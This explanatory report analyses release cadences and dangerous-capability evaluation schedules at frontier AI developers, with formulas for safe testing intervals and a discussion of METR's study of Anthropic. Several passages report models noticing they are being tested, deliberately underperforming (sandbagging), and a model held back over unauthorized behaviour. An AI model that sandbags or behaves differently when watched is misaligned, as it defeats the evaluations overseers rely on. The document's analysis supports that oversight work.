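# How often frontier AI developers should release models and run safety evaluations

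## What is being scheduled, and what is uncertain about it?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Their developers repeatedly have to decide when to release a new model, that is, when to make it available outside the company. A developer may have a model that outperforms its last one but have completed only some of its dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The slower evaluations are still running, and some of the completed ones have ambiguous results. The developer can release the model now or wait for better evidence while rivals sell theirs.

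In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI held it back and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. At the time, OpenAI was raising money and competing hard for business customers with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a six-week delay at his own company as substantial, because only a few months often separate the leading American developers (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model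 to January*).

### The life of one model

Decisions about testing can start before the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that research and safety teams at its member companies often review planned training runs together to identify those likely to bring a jump in capability. They consider the planned computing power, changes to the algorithms, and whether the company intends the result as a major launch.

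Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large collection of text and other data. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, which a team can test while the run continues. The tests at this stage are mostly indicators that take little compute to measure, such as how well the checkpoint predicts text or how it scores on standard question sets. A score far from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to look closer. These results need careful interpretation, because a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions may do badly on a question set regardless of what it has absorbed.

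In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and carry out longer tasks. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process favours whatever scores well. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) sets out how capabilities can change in post-training as well as in pre-training. A test from the end of pre-training therefore soon goes out of date. OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) propose that structured safety documentation should exist before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

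Outside testers have mostly started later and had less access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that third-party evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through an external interface before deployment. This has started to change. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November 2026 agreements under which researchers from Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and METR, an independent evaluator, will study alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

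The last checkpoint of post-training is the release candidate, and it tends to get the heaviest testing because it is nearly the model users would get. Automated question sets take days, while work with human experts takes longer, up to several weeks for the most in-depth studies.

Developers often deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff and systems, before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each step forward. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, and in December 2026 it announced an additional 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help develop its successors, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

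The first outsiders to use the model are often trusted partners and red-teamers, who attack it to look for failures. The developer may also cap how many requests each user can make. Some members of the Frontier Model Forum open this limited access while their in-house evaluations are still running, if early indicators point to minimal risk. General release then extends access to customers or the public.

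After releasing a model, the developer may connect it to web search, increase how much text it can take in at once, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). The AI Security Institute, a British government body, treats such changes as reasons for a new evaluation, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute also tests models after release to see how they perform in use and to have a baseline for the next model.

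### Three paces

Frontier AI development has three schedules. The pace of capability growth is how fast a developer's best model improves, whether or not outsiders can use it. The pace of evaluation is how often the developer measures what its models can do. The pace of release is how often outsiders get a better model.

Suppose a developer's best internal model improves a little every month, and the developer evaluates and releases models every three months. If it switches to releasing every six months, the internal model still improves at the same rate and testers still evaluate it quarterly, but customers wait longer and then get a larger improvement. If instead a better training method doubles the monthly improvement, the schedule stays the same, but each quarterly evaluation has to cover twice as much change. The developer could respond by testing every six weeks without changing its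 training or releases.

Events in late 2026 show the same separation. OpenAI slowed release when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Mathur also reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January, which affects capability growth. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian summary of Axios reporting, relays employees' accounts that unreleased models at both companies surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some of them may never reach the public. Outsiders cannot check these accounts. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models in the same month, but if the employees are right, anyone who judged the frontier by publicly available models would have underestimated it.

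### Why a developer does not know exactly what its model can do

A test records what a model did under the conditions the testers set. How close that comes to the model's full ability depends on elicitation, the testers' efforts to draw that ability out. They can write better instructions, fine-tune the model for the task, or build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it.

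Testing methods can greatly affect how capable a model appears. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long superseded, exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. When another team gave the same model new scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded if the testers had tried harder. In an October 2024 entry on its web page of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged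 the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities, as it does when testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring. The AI Security Institute therefore keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Test scores are also subject to ordinary statistical error. If a model completes 30 of 50 tasks, its score is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% range is therefore roughly 46% to 74%, so a developer that had decided to act at 70% could not tell from this test whether its model had reached that threshold. Four times as many tasks would halve the error. Even then, the calculation assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, but real attacks do not come from a standard set. The AI Security Institute found that performance can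 vary greatly between one area of cybersecurity and another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about performance in the others.

Some tests stop being informative because models have become too good at them. Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning models answer nearly every question correctly, a stronger model has little room to score higher. A move from 98% to 99% could reflect either a small or a large improvement in ability. Developers then write harder tests, which takes more time.

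A model may also behave differently during testing. It may notice signs that a task is artificial, and it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Even developers are unsure how common this is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibilities that awareness of evaluation is more common than the company believes and that its models have stronger covert capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum considers a surprisingly low score a reason for more testing, since it may result from a faulty set-up or deliberate underperformance.

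Finally, a result can be accurate when it is measured and wrong six months later, even if the model hasn't changed. A model that fails an assessment with today's tools may pass it with tools released next year. Users may also combine two models, one good at producing ideas and the other at carrying them out, to get past an obstacle that stopped each model alone. The developer controls some of these additions, such as its own fine-tuning service, but not the software that other people write.

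### Today's model and the next one

All of this uncertainty is about an existing model, and testers can reduce it with more time but cannot eliminate it. Nobody can test the next model yet, so the developer has to infer what it will do from the current one.

Developers usually rely on precursor capabilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. If today's model cannot complete the separate steps of a cyberattack, the developer assumes that a somewhat larger model will not carry out the whole attack. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the simple skill and the dangerous one may be smaller than the developer thought, so the dangerous skill appears before the next scheduled test. Or both skills may appear at once, without warning. Spending two more weeks testing today's model would do little to address either problem. Anthropic also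 lists sudden change with scale among the limitations in its *Risk Report*.

Uncertainty about the current model mainly affects how long developers should test it before letting more people use it, while uncertainty about its successor affects how soon they should test again.

### The terms of a schedule

Developers base their schedules on capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Thresholds can apply at different stages. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also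 needs them during development.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote of "preliminary evidence" that its coming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic had concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

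A safety buffer is the gap between the capability level at which a developer acts and the level that is dangerous. Suppose experts would consider a model dangerous once it could guide a novice through eight of the ten steps of a hazardous laboratory procedure. A developer that starts work on safeguards when the model can manage five has a buffer of three steps. That buffer has to be large enough to cover both the error in the test and any capability the model gains before the next one.

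Developers compare training runs by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and is a rough measure of capability. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic gives the example that three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient is a ninefold increase in effective compute. Barnett and Thiergart point out that some safety frameworks use the term more broadly, to cover anything that makes models more capable.

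The evaluation interval is the longest gap a developer allows between full evaluations, measured in time or in growth in effective compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published policies, checks whether a policy specifies either. A developer might require a new evaluation after three months, or sooner if progress is fast enough that effective compute grows fourfold before then.

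A trigger is an event that requires an evaluation regardless of the date. Suppose a developer completes a full evaluation in March and has the next one due in June. In April, it lets the model use the web and run code. If its policy treats new tools as a trigger, testing starts again in April. Otherwise, users could have the more capable system for two months before anyone measures what it can do.

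## How often are frontier models released, and how long are they tested first?

The largest developers release a new model every few weeks, but most of these models are smaller or cheaper than the developer's best existing model. OpenAI's public list of releases contains five GPT-6 language models from September and October 2026: GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (both 22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) and GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October). OpenAI presented Astra as its most intelligent model and GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price.

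Industry-wide counts of model releases depend on what is included. NDTV reported that the major American developers launched 10 to 12 or more models in September 2026, counting variants and updates. It also cited a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 models from ten Chinese companies. The two counts may follow different rules, so they are weak evidence about which country's developers release more often.

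For safety testing, the more useful figure is the gap between successive versions of a developer's most capable model. Most of the dates for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's list. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) presented that model as the company's new flagship, but Anthropic later placed the Fable line above Opus. The table uses 9 June 2026 as the release date for Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, that day. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026) covered the next version on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Fable 5.2 under 9 November. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

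| Developer | Model | Date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | Two to three months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 69 to 96 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
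| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | – |

In this small set, developers replaced their best public model about every two to three months. OpenAI's last gap between releases would have been shorter if the company had not held back GPT-6.1 Astra. New generations come out much less often. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about thirteen months before GPT-6 Astra.

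### What changes from one version to the next

Version numbers don't reliably show how much a model has changed. A new release may use a new base model, meaning the product of a fresh pre-training run, or it may be an existing base model with more post-training. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". Such a leap could have come from a larger pre-training run, more reinforcement learning or both. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*, a Turkish report, describes the GPT-6.2 models as an update within the same generation that completes hard tasks with fewer output tokens (the word fragments that a model produces). Further post-training would explain that, but a new base model could too.

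Fable 5.2 also looks like a modest update at first. *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*, from CNA, reports that it produces text up to 30% faster than its predecessor, communicates more clearly and costs less. These changes have little bearing on whether a model could help with an attack. But on the same day, Anthropic released a companion model, Mythos 5.2, to approved organizations. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, the company claims that Mythos 5.2 identifies more software vulnerabilities than earlier models and is better at reproducing and fixing them. A developer that ran full evaluations only when the first digit of the version number changed would not have measured that improvement.

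The pairing also affects how much testing a launch needs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two were the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable was open to everyone but Mythos only to approved users. One set of capability tests can therefore cover both, but the safeguards need separate tests because Mythos may answer a request that Fable blocks.

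A model may also be released well before most people can use it. OpenAI began extending GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 October, 34 days after releasing Astra. Commercial plans probably influence release dates too. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 the day before it began presenting its planned share sale to investors.

A company can produce new models internally on a different schedule from its public releases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026, or roughly one every month or six weeks. The models have codenames, so outsiders cannot tell whether any became Fable 5.2. Anthropic's testers had new models to examine in each of those periods, whether or not the company released them.

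### How fast capability grows between releases

To track progress, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, the highest METR had recorded at that point. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

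METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The AI Security Institute later calculated 4.2 months from the 80% horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

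These rates can be used to estimate how much horizons grow over a typical gap between releases. If horizons double every D days, they grow by a factor of 2^(g/D) over a gap of g days. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 107 days, horizons would grow 44% in the 56 days between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and 72% in the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On the old seven-month trend, they would grow 20% and 31%. These are averages for the frontier and a weak guide to any one release, because individual models depart from the trend.

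The measure has also become unreliable for the strongest models. Few of METR's tasks are very long, so when a model completes most of them, its limit is hard to estimate. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was already above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May 2026. Applying a 3.5-month doubling time to the models of late 2026 therefore means extrapolating from older ones.

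### METR's study of Anthropic

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

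METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

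METR judged overall, drawing partly on the interviews and other data, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. At METR's central estimate, a developer that used to evaluate every 13 weeks would now need to test every six and a half weeks to keep the same amount of progress between evaluations. The interval would be ten weeks if the figure were 1.3, and just over four if it were 3.

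The result depends partly on models the public cannot use. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Mythos. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. Outsiders who measure progress from public releases may therefore notice a change in pace months after the developer could have.

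There are good reasons to treat the doubling as provisional:

- Other reasonable choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate.
- When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.
- The tasks behind the index are easy to check, and many of the benchmarks are close to saturation. Progress on less tidy work could be slower.
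- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates of their own productivity gains, up to twelvefold. METR considered these very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because a researcher who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

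The cause matters because if each model helps staff build the next one sooner, a testing interval based on last year's pace will soon be too long. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on them. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

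Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The worry about helping rivals is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for a number that Anthropic has a commercial interest in.

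In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

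### How long developers test before release

The time available to test a model can be longer or shorter than the gap since the developer's previous release. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, but it could have started testing the newer model before it released the older one. A developer could also wait three months between releases and give its testers only the last week.

The best-known figures on testing time come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, summarized in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By 2025 it was giving safety evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models. One tester called this "reckless", and some researchers at OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping people make biological weapons.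 OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and its tests on "near final" versions of its models.

OpenAI's answer explains part of the change. Once a team has built an automated test, it can rerun the test on the next model in days, whereas some of the six months spent on GPT-4 probably went into working out how to test such a system. Testing a near-final checkpoint lets developers do the work earlier but doesn't reduce it. Some releases also need less testing because they change less. A few days may be enough to confirm that a cheaper version of a model that has already passed a full evaluation scores lower than the original on every dangerous capability test.

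Automated tests do not replace slower studies with human experts. A developer that tests a near-final checkpoint also has to show that later training did not change the result. A one-week testing window is therefore much more worrying for a model that may have crossed a capability threshold than for a minor update. City AM's account supports the claim that OpenAI allowed less time for testing, but it does not give testing times for each model, so we cannot firmly conclude how much this reduced safety.

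Developers also have a stronger reason to hurry than they did in 2023. During six months of testing, the frontier's time horizon grows about 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, and about 3.3-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months. If a developer tested a model today for as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4, the model could be well behind rivals' products by its release.

Testing time can mean the time a developer spends on its own tests or the time it gives outside evaluators. City AM refers only to "safety evaluators", which could mean either group. A developer's staff can start on early checkpoints, so their work may last for months even if the final version gets only a few days. Companies seldom say how long their testing took. Goel reports that Anthropic did extensive safety testing on the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but gives no number of days. "Extensive" could describe a week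 of many automated tests or two months of expert work.

Outside testers often get much less time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. The testers who described these cases were anonymous, and Axios did not say how many there were or which models they had tested. The report is good evidence that some testers get very little time, but not that this is typical.

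Limited access to a model can constrain outside researchers as much as a short deadline. Axios found that they often have to share a single connection with capped usage. A team that wants to run 100 cyberattack tasks ten times each needs 1,000 runs. If its share of the connection allows 100 runs a day, that takes ten days, and in five days it could run only half the tasks. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error would rise from about 5 percentage points to 7, and the team would learn nothing about the tasks it left out. Doubling either the daily cap or the five-day deadline would let it run all 100 tasks.

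METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that a developer can give outsiders much deeper access. But METR was studying the company's rate of progress, and no launch had to wait for its findings. Pre-release testers usually depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testing windows are short and access is limited. METR has also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

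Even testers with enough time and access need hard enough tests, which have become expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the vulnerabilities alone would cost $1 million to $2 million for a test that used 20 of them.

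## How long can a developer safely go between evaluations?

Test results go out of date as a developer's models improve, so the developer has to test again early enough to finish the tests and put safeguards in place before a model becomes dangerous. The longest safe interval depends on the size of the safety buffer, how far the tests understate a model's ability, how fast capability grows, and how long testing and safeguards take. The formula below illustrates how these quantities interact, but nobody knows their values well enough to treat the answer as a rule.

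### An illustrative limit

The calculation uses effective compute as its measure of capability and treats one level, D, as dangerous.

1. The developer acts when a test puts a model at D/B or above, where B is the safety buffer. If B is 6, it acts once a model appears to have reached a sixth of the dangerous level.
2. Tests may understate capability by a factor of u. If u is 2, a model that appears to be at D/6 may really be at D/3. In general, a model can reach uD/B before the tests show that it is time to act.
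3. In the worst case, the model reaches that point the day after an evaluation. The developer learns nothing until the next one, T years later, and then needs another L years to finish testing and install safeguards.
4. Effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, so over that whole period it grows by g^(T + L). The model must still be no higher than D at the end, which requires (uD/B) × g^(T + L) ≤ D.
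5. D cancels out, and taking logarithms gives the limit:

T ≤ ln(B/u) / ln(g) − L

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy gives two examples of growth in effective compute, neither of which is a measurement. The baseline is ninefold growth a year. If the pace of progress doubles, the developer makes two years' progress in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year.

A buffer of 6 has a precedent. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, called for tests that would give a warning before a model came within a factor of six, in effective compute, of a critical level. The other two values are assumptions that tests understate capability by a factor of two and that testing and safeguards take two months.

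With ninefold annual growth, a model uses up a threefold buffer in ln(3)/ln(9) years, or six months. The developer needs two months to test and install safeguards, so it can go at most four months between evaluations. With 81-fold growth, the buffer lasts three months, which leaves one. Doubling the growth rate on a logarithmic scale shortens the interval by three quarters because the developer still needs the same two months.

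The faster rate is plausible, given METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. If ninefold growth was the old rate, the limit between evaluations would be 2.6 months at METR's lower estimate of 1.3 times that rate, and zero at its upper estimate of 3 times. The conversion is rough because METR measured progress mainly with benchmark scores. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has activated part of its scaling policy. That alone doesn't show the company thinks its pace has doubled, because the policy also covers several other risks.

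Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumptions | Limit at 9x growth a year | Limit at 81x growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| B = 6, u = 2, L = 2 months | 4.0 months | 1.0 month |
| Tests do not understate capability (u = 1) | 7.8 months | 2.9 months |
| Tests understate it threefold (u = 3) | 1.8 months | No safe interval |
| The buffer is half as large (B = 3) | 0.2 months | No safe interval |
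| Testing and safeguards take one month | 5.0 months | 2.0 months |
| Testing and safeguards take three months | 3.0 months | No safe interval |

Where the table shows no safe interval, even continuous testing would leave too little time to respond. The developer would need to change something else, such as responding at a lower level of capability or building safeguards before any test shows they are needed.

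A developer could also stop training when a test result reaches a warning level. Under Google's 2024 framework, if a model reached that level before safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. The model does not improve during a full pause, so the time spent building safeguards no longer uses up the buffer, but the time spent testing before the decision to pause still does. Pausing public release would not have the same effect if training continued.

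Under the same framework, a testing schedule could easily leave no time to respond. Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, the same factor as its minimum buffer. If a model passed the warning level just after one round of tests, it could reach the critical level just as the next round began. The real buffer could have been larger, because Google wanted tests that it was confident would give a warning before a model reached the critical level. But Google's researchers also tentatively proposed a trigger and said that a model that met it was likely to be within sixfold of the critical level. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that a developer that wants a sixfold buffer needs to be nearly certain that the model is still more than sixfold away.

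### Limits in compute and limits in time

In 2023, Anthropic described testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". Many schedules also set a limit in months.

Suppose a policy requires an evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months, whichever comes first. A fourfold increase takes ln(4)/ln(g) years, where g is the annual growth factor, or 7.6 months at ninefold growth and 3.8 months at 81-fold growth. The six-month limit therefore comes first at the slower rate, and the compute limit comes first at the faster rate. If the time limit were three months, it would come first at both rates, because effective compute would have to grow more than 256-fold a year to quadruple in under three months. Anthropic's move from three months to six thus made the compute limit matter more.

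A compute limit automatically shortens the interval between evaluations when progress speeds up. But it works only if the developer measures effective compute well, which is hard when gains come from better training data, new tools or reinforcement learning. A developer that overlooks one of these will think it has more time before the next evaluation than it does. A calendar limit still requires a test on the due date, even if the developer has overlooked some of these gains.

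Neither a fourfold limit nor a six-month one is strict enough under the main assumptions above. After allowing for understatement, the buffer covers only threefold growth, so a fourfold increase would exceed it even if testing and safeguards took no time. The largest safe increase between evaluations is about 2.1-fold at the slower rate and 1.4-fold at the faster one. It is smaller at the faster rate because the model improves more during the two months of testing and safeguards, so a fixed compute limit adjusts only partly to faster progress.

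### Frequent rushed tests or rare thorough ones

The formula assumes that a test, once the developer allows for u, always detects a model that has passed the action level. Real tests sometimes miss one, and rushed tests probably do so more often. A developer with a fixed testing budget therefore has to choose between many rushed tests and a few thorough ones.

Suppose a model crosses a capability threshold at a random moment between two tests. On average, the next test is half an interval away. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same half-interval delay in a model of financial monitoring. If each test misses the crossing with probability m, independently of the others, the developer needs m/(1 − m) further tests on average to notice it. The mean delay is therefore:

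T × (1/2 + m/(1 − m))

Rushed quarterly tests that miss 30% of the time give a mean delay of 3 × (0.5 + 0.43), or 2.8 months. Half-yearly tests that miss 10% of the time give 6 × (0.5 + 0.11), or 3.7 months. The quarterly tests have the shorter delay unless they miss more than about 42% of the time.

Averages can hide the cases that matter most. Three months after the crossing, a developer that tests quarterly has missed it 30% of the time. One that tests half-yearly has missed it 55% of the time, because half the time it hasn't run a test yet. After six months, the figures are 9% and 10%. Frequent testing mainly helps the developer notice early, which is valuable if safeguards take months to build. It makes little difference to the chance that a crossing goes unnoticed for more than six months.

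Splitting one thorough test into two rushed ones makes each test less accurate, but it can still lead to earlier detection. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a standard formula for the chance of missing an error, given the amount of evidence and a fixed false-alarm rate. The paper is about people and software checking work, but the formula also applies to safety evaluations. Suppose a half-yearly test misses 10% of crossings and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A quarterly test with half as much evidence and the same false-alarm rate would miss about 34%, but its mean delay in detecting a crossing would be 3.0 months, which is still shorter than the half-yearly test's.

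But the developer runs twice as many tests, so it gets twice as many false alarms a year. To keep the yearly number the same, it has to halve the false-alarm rate per test to 2.5%. Each quarterly test then misses about 46% of crossings, and the mean delay rises to 4.0 months, which is longer than under the half-yearly schedule. The better choice therefore depends partly on how disruptive a false alarm is. A developer can accept several a year if each one means a week of extra testing, but very few if each one stops a major training run.

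Fixed preparation work also favours fewer, longer tests. A team may need three weeks to fine-tune a model and recruit experts, however many questions it then asks. If the team split the budget for one test evenly between two, it would spend much more of the budget on preparation, and each test would yield less than half the evidence of the single test.

### When every test has the same blind spot

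The delay formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the crossing. That is reasonable if a test missed the crossing through bad luck, for example because its 50 tasks happened to be hard for the model, but not if the cause persists. A team that lacks the right software tools in March will probably still lack them in June. A model that deliberately underperforms in one test may do so in the next. The undetected evaluation awareness that Anthropic warns about could also affect every test in a series.

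Suppose each quarterly test still misses 30% of crossings, but a third of those misses come from a blind spot that all the tests share. Four tests in a row would then miss a crossing 10.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% if the misses were independent. Testing monthly would lower the figure to just over 10%, but no amount of repetition would bring it below 10%, because the method cannot detect the crossings in the blind spot. The mean delay before detection would be infinite unless someone eventually corrected the method.

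A developer in this position gains more from changing its tests than from repeating them. It could bring in an outside team with its own tools, give the model more attempts, or fine-tune the model on similar tasks. Even then the tests may not be fully independent, because different teams read the same research and often build on the same public benchmarks.

### A model of detection that depends on harder tests

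*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a theoretical model to examine what happens when a developer's tests cover some levels of danger better than others. The model places every dangerous capability on one scale, from mild to severe, and orders the tests along it. Each level has a sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which the tests detect that an AI model has reached it. Tests in this model never detect a level above the AI model's true ability, so the developer's estimate, which is the highest level detected, can be too low but never too high.

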